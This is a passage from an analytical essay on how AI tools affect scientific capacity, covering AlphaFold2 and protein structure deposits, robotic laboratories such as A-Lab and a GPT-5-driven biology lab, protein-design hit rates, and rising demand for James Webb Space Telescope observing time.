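The results may conflict partly because the two teams define a new structure differently. Mohnen and Gans group proteins that share at least 50% of their sequence, while Sun and colleagues use a threshold of 70%. If a protein shares 60% of its sequence with one already solved, Sun and colleagues would probably count its structure as new, but Mohnen and Gans would put it in a family that already has a structure. Both results could be right if laboratories moved towards proteins like this one. Neither team tests this explanation.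 The samples also differ, because Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that a curated database listed before 2017.

Estimates also conflict on whether AlphaFold2 led to more new *folds*, the overall shapes that many different proteins share. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that researchers using AlphaFold2 had 53% higher odds of producing a structure with a new fold. Mohnen and Gans estimate that deposits with new folds fell by 62% for fully covered proteins. Researchers with unusual proteins have the most reason to try AlphaFold2, which may explain the 53% figure even if the tool had no effect. It is too early to say whether AlphaFold2 has made experimenters more adventurous.

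### Biology and drug research

Most biologists who use protein structures do not solve them themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells join in zebrafish. It knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins work together to make this recognition possible. The team did not have to wait for someone to solve Tmem81's structure, but it still needed further experiments to test the idea, and these supported it.

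Hill and Stein looked for the same pattern across 546,646 proteins between 2017 and 2024. About 8% already had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2, so a prediction added little for them. For the other 92%, the prediction was often the first structural information available. Hill and Stein compared how many papers covered each group, excluding papers that report structures. After 2021, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how they counted papers. By 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40%.

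These percentages describe a shift in attention. In one of Hill and Stein's counts, recorded papers per protein fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones. Curators need time to add papers to the database, so the fall probably does not mean that research shrank. But the comparison also cannot show that biology as a whole sped up. The shift itself seems real, because Sun and colleagues found a similar one in a different collection of 248,191 papers that draw on structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers that dealt with genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend.

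Early drug research shows no such shift so far. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists begin by testing which small molecules stick to it. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and estimated a relative rise of 2% for the unsolved proteins. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the increase could be as large as the one in basic research. ChEMBL also misses much of the testing that companies do in private.

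A real delay would make sense, though, because chemists want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they look for a drug, and this usually takes experiments in cells and animals. Biologists had published far less about the unsolved proteins than about the solved ones, so more of this work remained to be done. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill goes further and argues that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. That is plausible for structure prediction, especially since most drug candidates later fail in human trials. But this evidence covers only one early step over three years, so it falls well short of supporting the claim for every task.

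### Do experimenters continue out of need or habit?

Hill and Stein raise the possibility that structural biologists keep solving structures because that is what they know how to do, even where a free prediction would serve just as well. They have spent their careers learning these methods, and many have tenure. If so, the steady flow of deposited structures is weak evidence that science still needs the experiments.

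Hill and Stein reply that the leading journals *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* publish these structures about as often as before. This is fairly weak evidence, since the referees are often structural biologists. A better reply is that the predictions have known faults. The developers of Phenix, a software package for solving structures, and their collaborators compared about 100 predictions with experimental results and found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. According to Berkeley Lab, one of the institutions involved, they concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and that experiments remain essential for confirming the details.

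AlphaFold2 also usually gives one shape per protein, while many proteins change shape as they work. A chemist may need to know what a protein looks like with a particular drug attached, or at a certain acidity. If experimenters were responding to such needs, the growth should be in structures that AlphaFold2 cannot supply. Mohnen and Gans found roughly this pattern. For fully covered proteins, follow-up deposits that show a new shape or an attached molecule rose by 98%, while those that extend or sharpen the basic structure rose by 23%, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero.

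Companies provide another check because they have less reason than tenured professors to pay for structures nobody needs. Mohnen and Gans estimate that follow-up deposits on fully covered proteins rose by 248% at industrial laboratories and 72% at academic ones. The industrial figure starts from a small base, and the difference between the two is only marginally significant, but the industrial increase is still hard to explain by academic habit.

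Some of the growth may still be unnecessary. Among follow-up deposits, the largest increase, 176%, was in those that re-measure a known structure without adding coverage, a new shape, an attached molecule or better quality. These could be valuable checks on predictions or easy publications, and Mohnen and Gans cannot fully separate the two.

Overall, laboratories seem to have kept doing experiments more out of need than habit, at least after AlphaFold2. Better models could change this. AlphaFold3, which was released in 2024 after the last deposits Hill and Stein counted, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. If models become reliable at this, laboratories will have less reason to run many of the types of experiment that have grown fastest.

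### The next model's training data

Later models will train on the PDB, as AlphaFold2 did, so the experiments that laboratories choose now will also shape those models. Mohnen and Gans found that, for fully covered proteins, deposits showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41%, and those with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by 22%. Models that predict movement and drug binding need this kind of data. However, deposits that were the first from their protein family fell by 49%, alongside the 62% fall in new folds. The archive is therefore gaining detail about familiar proteins faster than it is expanding to unfamiliar ones.

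Mohnen and Gans do not show that later models will be worse as a result. AlphaFold2 often does well on proteins with no solved relative, and a model that predicts drug binding may gain more from another hundred drug-bound structures than from a new fold. They are concerned that a laboratory that solves the structure of a protein very different from any in the archive bears the full cost and risk, while much of the benefit may go to whoever trains the next model. They suggest that grant programmes, research consortia or the developers themselves could reward such work. The Protein Structure Initiative did something similar by choosing proteins from large families with no solved structure.

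## Robotic laboratories in materials science and biology

AlphaFold gave biologists far more predicted protein structures than they could check by experiment, and materials scientists have a similar surplus of predicted crystals. Several groups have responded by automating the experiments too. In a *robotic* or *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. The idea predates the current generation of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to Adam, a machine that tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its successor Eve, which searched for drug compounds.

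### From 2.2 million crystals to 58 targets

In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a database of up to 2.2 million inorganic crystals that its AI predicted to be new and stable. Stable here means that a crystal's atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. That year A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days trying to make 58 predicted compounds. At that pace it would need about 1,800 years to try every crystal in GNoME, and a hundred such laboratories would need 18 years. Most of the crystals are probably not worth making, but it is hard to identify the useful ones in advance.

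Making AI-predicted materials by hand is too slow to keep up with the predictions. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, said in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that a chemist might succeed in two weeks or still have nothing after six months. The review *From prediction to realization* reports that AI had predicted millions of stable structures, of which laboratories had made several hundred.

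### One pass through A-Lab

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop of six steps:

1. *Choose a target.* Software searches the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, for compounds that should be stable and that a standard catalogue of known structures does not contain. It drops those that would react with air or that contain toxic, radioactive or very rare elements.
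2. *Propose a recipe.* A model trained on published syntheses suggests up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar materials. A second model suggests a temperature.
3. *Mix.* Machines weigh out the powders, blend them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dry the slurry.
4. *Heat.* A robot arm loads the samples into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the chosen temperature, stays there for four hours and cools.
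5. *Measure.* Another arm has the product ground to powder and puts it in an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan. Neural networks compare the pattern of scattered X-rays with the patterns that known and predicted crystals would give.
6. *Revise.* If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm works out which unwanted compounds formed along the way and proposes powders that should avoid them.

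Software can choose, propose and revise recipes very quickly, but it cannot shorten the time samples need in the furnace. Based on the heating rates, a recipe at 900 °C takes about seven hours before cooling begins, because atoms need time at high temperature to move between grains of powder. The four furnaces also limit capacity to 32 samples at a time.

A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Only 30% of them produced their target, so better recipes would have saved a great deal of furnace time. If the first recipe for each compound had worked, A-Lab would have needed only 36 samples to make the 36 compounds that the corrected paper counts as successes. It already avoided some runs by recording the reactions it observed. If two recipes led to the same intermediate compounds and one had failed, it did not pursue the other at higher temperatures. This cut the number of recipes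 worth testing by up to 80% for some targets.

The four-hour hold was also a compromise. A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and 11 of those failures involved slow reactions. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the targets. Longer heating would probably have raised the success rate but reduced the number of recipes tested per day.

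### Were the compounds new?

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, as the paper was first titled, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. The researchers obtained two more by hand, bringing the total to 43. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new.

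Most of the dispute concerns *disorder*. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed crystal of their chlorides. Disordered crystals are hard to simulate, so the calculated crystals in the Materials Project database are all ordered, with each element in its own positions. A material that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered compound. An X-ray scan may not distinguish the two forms, especially if the elements have similar numbers of electrons.

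Leeman and colleagues judged about two thirds of the claimed successes to be known disordered materials. In other cases, they found that a mixture of known compounds fitted the scan better, or that A-Lab had identified its product correctly but others had already reported it. They argued more broadly that researchers must try to explain their measurements with known materials before claiming a discovery, and that the automated analysis was not reliable enough to do this.

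Szymanski and colleagues, the A-Lab team, replied in an *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the scans by hand, confirmed 36 compounds and classed four as inconclusive. They also removed one target that they had included in the training data by mistake, which makes the count 36 of 57. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues would regard it as a different material. The two groups still differ on how often the predictions came true, but the A-Lab team no longer claims to have discovered dozens of materials.

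The robots mixed, heated and scanned as intended, and most of A-Lab's errors arose in reading the scans and in checking what other chemists had already published. AI has become much better at both tasks since 2023, so this may be the easiest part of A-Lab to fix. Better analysis won't fix every error, because it can't recover a difference that the scan did not record. Settling those cases takes other instruments or purer samples.

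*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how reliable the predictions are. It reports attempts by people, rather than robots, to make 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or close to it. The team counted a prediction as correct only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 (9%) passed. A fourth had a previously unreported structure, though not the predicted one, and ten were disordered. Although the team was looking out for previously reported compounds, it discovered only in a later literature search that other chemists had already made three of its targets.

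Di Gianluca and colleagues also compare earlier attempts, which succeeded with anywhere from none of 15 compounds to 15 of 16. The group that made 15 of 16 worked only within one chemical family that chemists understand well. A general success rate for predicted crystals therefore means little without a description of how researchers chose the candidates.

### A-Lab and later projects

A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and has added tests of battery materials. It still needs people at night, because the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a powder runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the fault remotely. Ceder's team is installing a furnace system that will follow each reaction as it happens. At present the researchers see only the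 starting powders and the final product. The new system should yield more information from each run, though it won't speed up the reactions, and the team hopes to learn enough to predict which recipes will work.

Other groups have tried to choose better targets. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) scored compounds from GNoME and two other databases by how likely a laboratory was to be able to make them. In three days of experiments, they tried to make 16 of the compounds and succeeded with seven. But according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven had already been reported. This supports the scoring method, since someone had already made those six, but it also means the work added only one new material.

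*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) reviews 28 automated research systems and argues that they should report attempts, valid experiments and confirmed findings separately. These counts differed widely at A-Lab, which tried 353 recipes in 2023 and made 36 target materials, few or none of them new to science. A hundredfold increase in speed applies only to the number of attempts.

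### GPT-5 and a robotic biology laboratory

Robots are better suited to some biology experiments than to handling solid powders, because these experiments consist of moving small volumes of liquid between standard plastic plates. In 2025 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston that Ginkgo Bioworks operates by remote control. The companies chose *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The experimenter breaks open bacteria, keeps the fluid that contains their protein-making machinery, and adds DNA for the desired protein along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The amounts interact in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a cheap mixture takes many trials.

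Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells, robots filled and measured the plates, and GPT-5 received the results for the next round. The cost of making a gram of a standard fluorescent test protein fell by 40%, from $698 for the best published mixture to $422. The yield per litre rose by 27%.

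OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. In the technical report, those totals cover the whole campaign, and the six rounds that GPT-5 designed account for 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. Only two of the 480 designs had fundamental flaws.

The biology accounted for little of the campaign's length. A plate normally incubated for 20 hours, so six incubations back to back would have taken five days. The other 25 or so weeks were spent running hundreds of plates through the machines and changing the process between rounds. The last three rounds took only two months, and with more robots and fewer interruptions a similar campaign could probably finish in a few weeks. In a materials laboratory or a clinic, the experiment itself takes up much more of the total time.

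People still did much of the work. They prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots. When GPT-5's notes pointed to erratic measurements, staff reformulated some of the stock solutions. They also bought extra ingredients that the model had suggested. The lowest-cost result, $422, comes from a follow-up test that people ran by hand in two-millilitre tubes. The same mixture made about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached it.

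GPT-5's contribution is hard to determine. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, just after the staff had improved both the DNA and the bacterial fluid, and the researchers had given the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture. Smith and colleagues do not report a parallel run in which a human expert or an ordinary optimisation program chose mixtures for the same robots. The campaign is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of experiments competently, but weaker evidence that its judgement lowered the cost.

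The result also applies to a narrow range of proteins so far. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in quantities large enough to see on a standard gel.

### How a better hit rate adds capacity

GPT-5 improved a mixture step by step, using the result of each test to plan the next. In other searches each candidate either passes or fails, and the hit rate is the main measure of success. In November 2026 OpenAI published tests of this kind in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its model GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medically important target proteins, including one that some cancers use to evade the immune system. Specialised models helped turn the shapes into amino acid sequences and select candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron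 a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the proteins and 35 attached to their target, a hit rate of 10.9%.

If a fraction p of candidates pass, a laboratory needs an average of 1/p tests for each success, which is 100 tests at a hit rate of 1% and about nine at 11%. A laboratory that runs 900 tests a month would average nine successes at the lower rate and 99 at the higher rate, using the same equipment. Getting 99 successes a month at the lower rate would take ten more laboratories of the same size. The next table also gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming that candidates pass or fail independently.

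| Hit rate | Average tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of a success | Largest possible further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 100-fold |
| 11% | 9 | 26 | 9-fold |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 2-fold |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 | 1.4-fold |

Better prediction therefore has the same effect as adding capacity, up to the limit in the last column. OpenAI's antibody tests were already close to that limit. The model redesigned parts of small antibodies that were known to attach to a target, which is much easier than designing antibodies from nothing, and 128 of the 182 new versions also attached (the 70% in the last row).

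An average hit rate can also hide large differences between targets. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for the hardest. If Onava had divided the 322 candidates equally among the targets, the hit rates would have been about 28% for the first of these targets and 1.6% for the hardest, or about 64 tests per success.

The 1% in the table is only an illustration, and the 11% does not show that GPT-6.2 is better than earlier tools. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported higher hit rates. It adds that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as attachment. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that scientists also worry that some of the model's results may reproduce its training data. Attaching to the target is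 also only the first of many tests that a drug must pass.

Filtering could help materials scientists in the same way. For most of their 34 targets, Di Gianluca and colleagues list the probability of disorder that an existing model calculates from the chemical formula alone. At least 14 targets had a probability above 50%, and none of those 14 became a new ordered compound. The three clear successes all had probabilities of 20% or less. Leaving out the 14 would have raised the hit rate from 9% to 15% without losing any of the three successes. The sample is small and the filter was applied in hindsight, but the result suggests that existing calculations could prevent a fair share of the failures in materials synthesis.

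### The execution gap

The calculation assumes that a laboratory can make every candidate it wants to test. That is often reasonable for proteins, because cells and cell-free mixtures build any protein from DNA by the same process, though some only in tiny amounts. Most medicines, however, are small molecules. Each needs its own sequence of chemical reactions, and no general machine exists for making them.

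In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the resulting problem the *execution gap*. AI can design promising molecules quickly, but many of them, particularly those with structures as intricate as natural ones, take months or years to make. Molecules that score well on a computer also often perform worse than expected once they are made.

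If making a molecule takes ten reactions in a row and each has an 80% chance of working as planned, the whole route works only about 11% of the time. Raising each reaction's chance to 95% would raise that to about 60%, so even modest improvements in predicting single reactions could save a lot of laboratory time.

Coley helped build a robotic platform that made drug molecules by routes an AI had planned, but it worked only within narrow limits. Part of the gap between planning a synthesis and carrying it out is missing detail, because a written recipe leaves out much of what a chemist does without thinking. Coley compares the task to the classroom exercise of writing instructions for a robot to make a sandwich. Better language models should be able to supply more of this detail. The rest of the gap is physical. Powders stick, thick liquids clog tubes and some intermediate compounds are too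 delicate to handle, so progress on these problems depends on better robots and sensors.

In Coley's view, today's robotic laboratories work quickly but can test only the hypotheses that their equipment allows. A laboratory built for cell-free mixtures cannot make a battery material. Existing machines are unlikely to be able to make the molecules that medicine and industry most need, so a wider range of possible experiments would be more valuable than a larger number of similar ones. Coley would judge a robotic laboratory by how much it speeds up learning rather than by how many experiments it runs in a day.

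### The case for building more

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, told Scientific American that about 90% of attempts in the field fail. He thinks researchers can either automate and run far more experiments at the same failure rate, or build better models of disease so that fewer fail. His institute prefers better models, but it also runs a $1 million automated system for studying gut microbes in cattle, staffed by one engineer and one microbiologist.

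The argument for more capacity is strongest where a single test is short and cheap. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. In each one, a microscope photographs the cells in one tiny well of a 1,536-well plate. The figure is therefore hard to compare with A-Lab's 21 recipes a day, each of which takes up a place in a furnace for many hours. Recursion has several drug candidates in human trials, which its robots cannot speed up.

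Faster experiments may also lead researchers to ask better questions. Ceder says that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the problem, while those who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. AI systems benefit from quick answers for another reason, since they can complete more rounds of experiments in a year and base each on the last.

Robots save labour, but every test still uses materials. Smith and colleagues found that reagents and other supplies, not staff, accounted for most of the cost of their experiments. A laboratory that runs a hundred times as many tests will therefore need a far larger budget unless each test becomes smaller or cheaper. Their project could help by making protein synthesis cheaper, which would lower the cost of testing AI-designed proteins.

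Governments and investors are already spending heavily on robotic laboratories. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to connect AI models with automated facilities and data at the national laboratories. Michael Witherell, the director of Berkeley Lab, says the aim is to double the pace of science. The National Science Foundation is working on common standards for equipment and data. Without them, laboratories would have trouble sharing experiments or learning from one another's results.

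Lila Sciences, a start-up that trains scientific AI on data from its own laboratories, says it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1% of what the leading effort in the field spent. The treatment reprogrammes a patient's immune cells inside the body. Scientific American notes that the cost figure comes from a company case study and is not an independently established benchmark. Lila's chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, doubts that more experiments alone will produce great discoveries. He thinks brute-force experimentation yields a slightly better drug, while most Nobel-level discoveries were limited by intelligence and came from connecting separate areas of a field.

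So far there is more evidence that robotic laboratories can run many experiments than that they speed up discovery. The Ginkgo campaign measured a gain on one protein, and A-Lab showed that robots can work through hundreds of recipes in weeks. Across materials science, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the rate at which laboratories discover and make new materials. Most of these facilities are only a few years old, so the effect may not have had time to appear. But the paper also points out that published recipes often omit the conditions that determine whether a synthesis works, and that sometimes nobody knows what those conditions are. Robots that record every temperature and every failure could supply that information, even when they discover little.

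## The James Webb Space Telescope: dividing a fixed supply of observing time

Astronomers share a single James Webb Space Telescope, so they can't add observing time the way a company can add protein tests by buying more robots. NASA launched Webb with the European and Canadian space agencies in December 2021. The telescope collects infrared light and is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Scientists of any nationality can apply to use it. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which operates Webb, calls for proposals about once a year and chooses among them.

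Republic of Science counts astronomy among the fields that already have more hypotheses than their instruments can test. As AI makes ideas easier to generate, other sciences may end up in the same position.

### How many hours there are

A year has 8,760 hours, and Webb can observe during almost all of them. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that STScI awarded 8,009 hours for Cycle 5, the observing year that began on 1 July 2026. That is 91% of a year, including overheads such as turning the telescope towards a target. Observations left over from earlier cycles will take up about 20% of the year, leaving at most about 7,000 hours for new ones. At least 1,000 of the awarded hours will have to wait until after June 2027.

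STScI is offering slightly less time in Cycle 6, up to 7,700 hours. Its *JWST New Features and Updates* describes this as a compromise. A large stock of approved programmes means schedulers can nearly always find something useful for Webb to observe, but it also means each programme takes longer to finish.

### Eighteen hours requested for each hour offered

The *oversubscription rate* is the number of hours requested divided by the number offered. STScI's *JWST Cycle 1 General Observer Submission Statistics* (2020) put it at 4.1 for the first call. STScI announced record numbers of proposals for later calls in *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*, *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) and *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025). The newest figures come from STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers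 Opportunity*, a news page for telescope users. The table covers five of the six calls so far.

| Cycle | Year of deadline | Proposals | Hours requested | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | 1,173 | 24,500 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2023 | 1,931 | 48,800 | 9 |
| 4 | 2024 | 2,377 | 78,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 2025 | 2,935 | 101,751 | 13 |
| 6 | 2026 | 3,639 | 138,460 | 18 |

STScI will announce the Cycle 6 awards in March 2027. In Cycle 5, it accepted 254 of the 2,855 valid proposals (8.9%) and awarded 8% of the hours requested.

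It is hard to tell how much of this growth AI has caused. Proposals rose by 23%, 23% and 24% in the last three calls, with no sudden jump as language models improved. Gizmodo reports that the number of scientists leading proposals rose by almost 17% in Cycle 5, so the average leader submitted only about 6% more proposals. AI may have helped some newcomers to apply, but Webb's success probably attracted many of them.

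Requests at other observatories don't settle whether AI is increasing demand for telescope time. The European Southern Observatory (ESO, 2025) reported that the time requested on its telescopes in Chile had roughly doubled. But ESO's *Paranal Observatory Statistics* notes that this was its first call for proposals to cover a full year instead of six months, which could explain the doubling without AI. Requests for time on the ALMA radio telescope, also in Chile, came to 8.7 times the available hours in 2026, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026).

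The evidence is stronger for research grants. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders by the Research on Research Institute. The funders received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How reviewers choose

STScI assigns proposals to reviewers by the number of hours requested. In Cycle 5, 322 outside experts, each working alone, graded requests for 20 hours or less. Another 191 scientists in 18 panels reviewed most requests for 20 to 130 hours, and two executive committees reviewed the largest. The panels first graded every proposal individually, then met to discuss and regrade the top 30 to 35%. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal. They sent ranked lists to STScI's director, who made the final decision about five months after the original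 deadline.

Each panel starts with a share of the hours proportional to the time its proposals request. Suppose two panels have 800 hours between them and each receives requests for 5,000 hours, so each can award 400. If AI helps astronomers in one field double their requests, their panel's share rises to 533 hours and the other's falls to 267. The rule makes sense when a proposal takes weeks of work, because requests then reflect how much astronomers care about a subject. As proposals get easier to write, requests become a worse measure of that interest.

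### When proposals become cheap to write

The effort of writing a proposal also limits how many people submit. Suppose a programme is worth V to the team that wins it, a proposal costs c to write, and STScI accepts S of the n proposals it receives. If all proposals have the same chance, teams will keep submitting until the expected gain, V × S/n, falls to c. The number of proposals is then

n = VS/c.

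If AI halves c, n doubles. The total writing effort, n × c, stays at VS, so astronomers as a group save no time, and the reviewers have twice as much to read. The effect should be smaller in practice, because real teams differ in ability and don't calculate so precisely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They observe that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, which suggests that producing papers is not the bottleneck. They compare AI tools that increase output to extra lanes on a road where a tollbooth causes the delay. The extra lanes do not speed drivers up and may make the queue worse.

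More proposals could still improve the science, because STScI would have more good ones to choose from. If the scientific value of proposals follows a bell curve, the average value of the accepted ones depends on how selective STScI is and how closely reviewers' grades correlate with scientific value. The table gives this average in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| Correlation of grades with value | 1 in 4 accepted | 1 in 18 accepted |
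|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect grading) | 1.27 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

If grading stays as accurate as before, having many more proposals leads to better programmes. But if hurried reviewing lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, the average falls from 0.64 to 0.61, and Webb's science gets slightly worse despite there being more than four times as many ideas to choose from. I chose these correlations only to illustrate the effect.

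The calculation also assumes that the extra proposals are as good and as varied as the old ones. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports a study of 5,700 confidential US grant proposals and 131,000 awards, which found that using language models led to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. If language models have the same effect on telescope proposals, the extra ones will improve the selection less than the table suggests. Webb's reviewers may already reject one of two programmes that would produce very similar results.

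In an early ESO experiment, Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues found that proposals adjusted with ChatGPT tended to get lower grades than the originals. Language models write far better now, so the result is probably out of date. Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat (2025) surveyed ESO's users and found that around 20 to 30% of the 827 respondents used language models to prepare proposals, but only about 3% used them to review proposals.

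### New rules for proposers and reviewers

STScI allows proposers to use generative AI. Under its *JWST Key Policies*, they must name the program and explain how they used it, and STScI disqualifies proposals that hide AI use or cite invented references. It can also reject near-identical proposals from the same team. According to a presentation by the astronomy group EURECA (2025), the AI policy and the penalty for multiple submissions were new in Cycle 5. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory is stricter. In *What's New in 25B?*, it tells proposers to use AI only to make their text more readable, not to generate content.

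These rules have had little visible effect on the number of proposals. STScI disqualified 75 proposals in Cycle 5, none of them for using AI, though its *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) records five warnings about AI use. Undisclosed AI text is hard to detect, and full disclosure doesn't make a proposal quicker to review. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz try to discourage mass submission by pointing out that the scientists who led the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

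Some funders limit the number of applications directly. The US National Institutes of Health now allows each lead researcher six a year, according to *Understanding the NIH's policy on AI* (2025). AERG's *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026) describes how the European Research Council announced restrictions on resubmitting failed proposals, then adjusted them after researchers objected. Caps protect reviewers, but they limit laboratories regardless of how good their ideas are.

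So far, STScI has instead changed how it reviews proposals. From Cycle 6, outside experts working alone will also grade most requests for 20 to 50 hours, which panels used to discuss. STScI assigns five experts to each proposal that goes to outside review, according to its *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*. It has also warned that anyone leading a Cycle 6 proposal may have to review in Cycle 7 or find a teammate to do it. The number of reviewers would then grow with the number of proposers, and applying would take more work. ESO already has proposers grade one another's smaller requests. In ESO's first year-long call, this system covered 70% of the proposals but only 24% of the time requested, and panels of experts judged the rest.

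AI could do some of the reviewing too. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of language-model agents that review and refine telescope proposals. STScI forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools because doing so would breach confidentiality, but a system on STScI's own computers might avoid that problem. A harder problem is that applicants could revise their proposals until a similar AI reviewer graded them highly, which would make the grades from STScI's system less informative.

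### Why a second Webb would not clear the queue

Some shared instruments are easier to expand. The operator of MAX IV, an X-ray ring in Lund, Sweden, similar to the ESRF, can sometimes add a beamline. MAX IV accepted 230 of 454 proposals in its autumn 2025 call. Oversubscription ranged from 1.07 at BioMAX, which biologists use for protein crystals, to 4.10 at CoSAXS. At the least crowded beamlines, AI could produce many more good ideas before access became the main limit.

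Webb cost about $10 billion and launched 17 years after construction began in 2004. A copy could reuse the design but would still need new mirrors, new instruments and years of testing. If it doubled the 7,700 hours on offer, the oversubscription ratio would fall from 18 to 9, about the level of 2024. If requests kept growing at the recent rate of about 36% a year, the ratio would return to 18 in less than three years.

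A new telescope can increase the demand for Webb as well as add observing time. NASA's Roman Space Telescope, which surveys wide areas of sky, launched on 30 August 2026. Howells (2026), in *The Planetary Society's Best of 2026 Winners*, reports that it should have fuel for more than 20 years instead of the planned five, which adds years of observing without another launch. Roman will also find objects that astronomers want Webb to examine in detail. In Cycle 5, STScI invited proposals to support Roman's work and awarded them about 305 hours.

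Some observations also depend on the timing of events in the sky. STScI approved seven Cycle 5 programmes that will start only if a particular kind of event occurs, such as an object striking Jupiter or Saturn, or a kilonova, the explosion that follows when two neutron stars collide. Some missed observations cannot be repeated, as DeBardeleben notes, and a telescope that opens in 2045 will not be able to observe an explosion whose light fades in 2027.

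Other programmes are limited by how long they must run. One will track the temperature of Neptune's upper atmosphere with 3.9 hours of observing in each of five yearly cycles. It needs less than 20 hours of Webb's time in total, but extra telescopes could not shorten it to one year.

### More science from the same hours

AI can help astronomers get more from each hour of observing, for example by recovering fainter signals. When random noise from background light limits a long exposure, the signal grows in proportion to the exposure time t, while the noise grows with √t. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows with √t, so an object half as bright needs four times the exposure to reach the same ratio. Software that removed 10% of the noise without changing the signal would improve the ratio as much as making the exposure 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as long.

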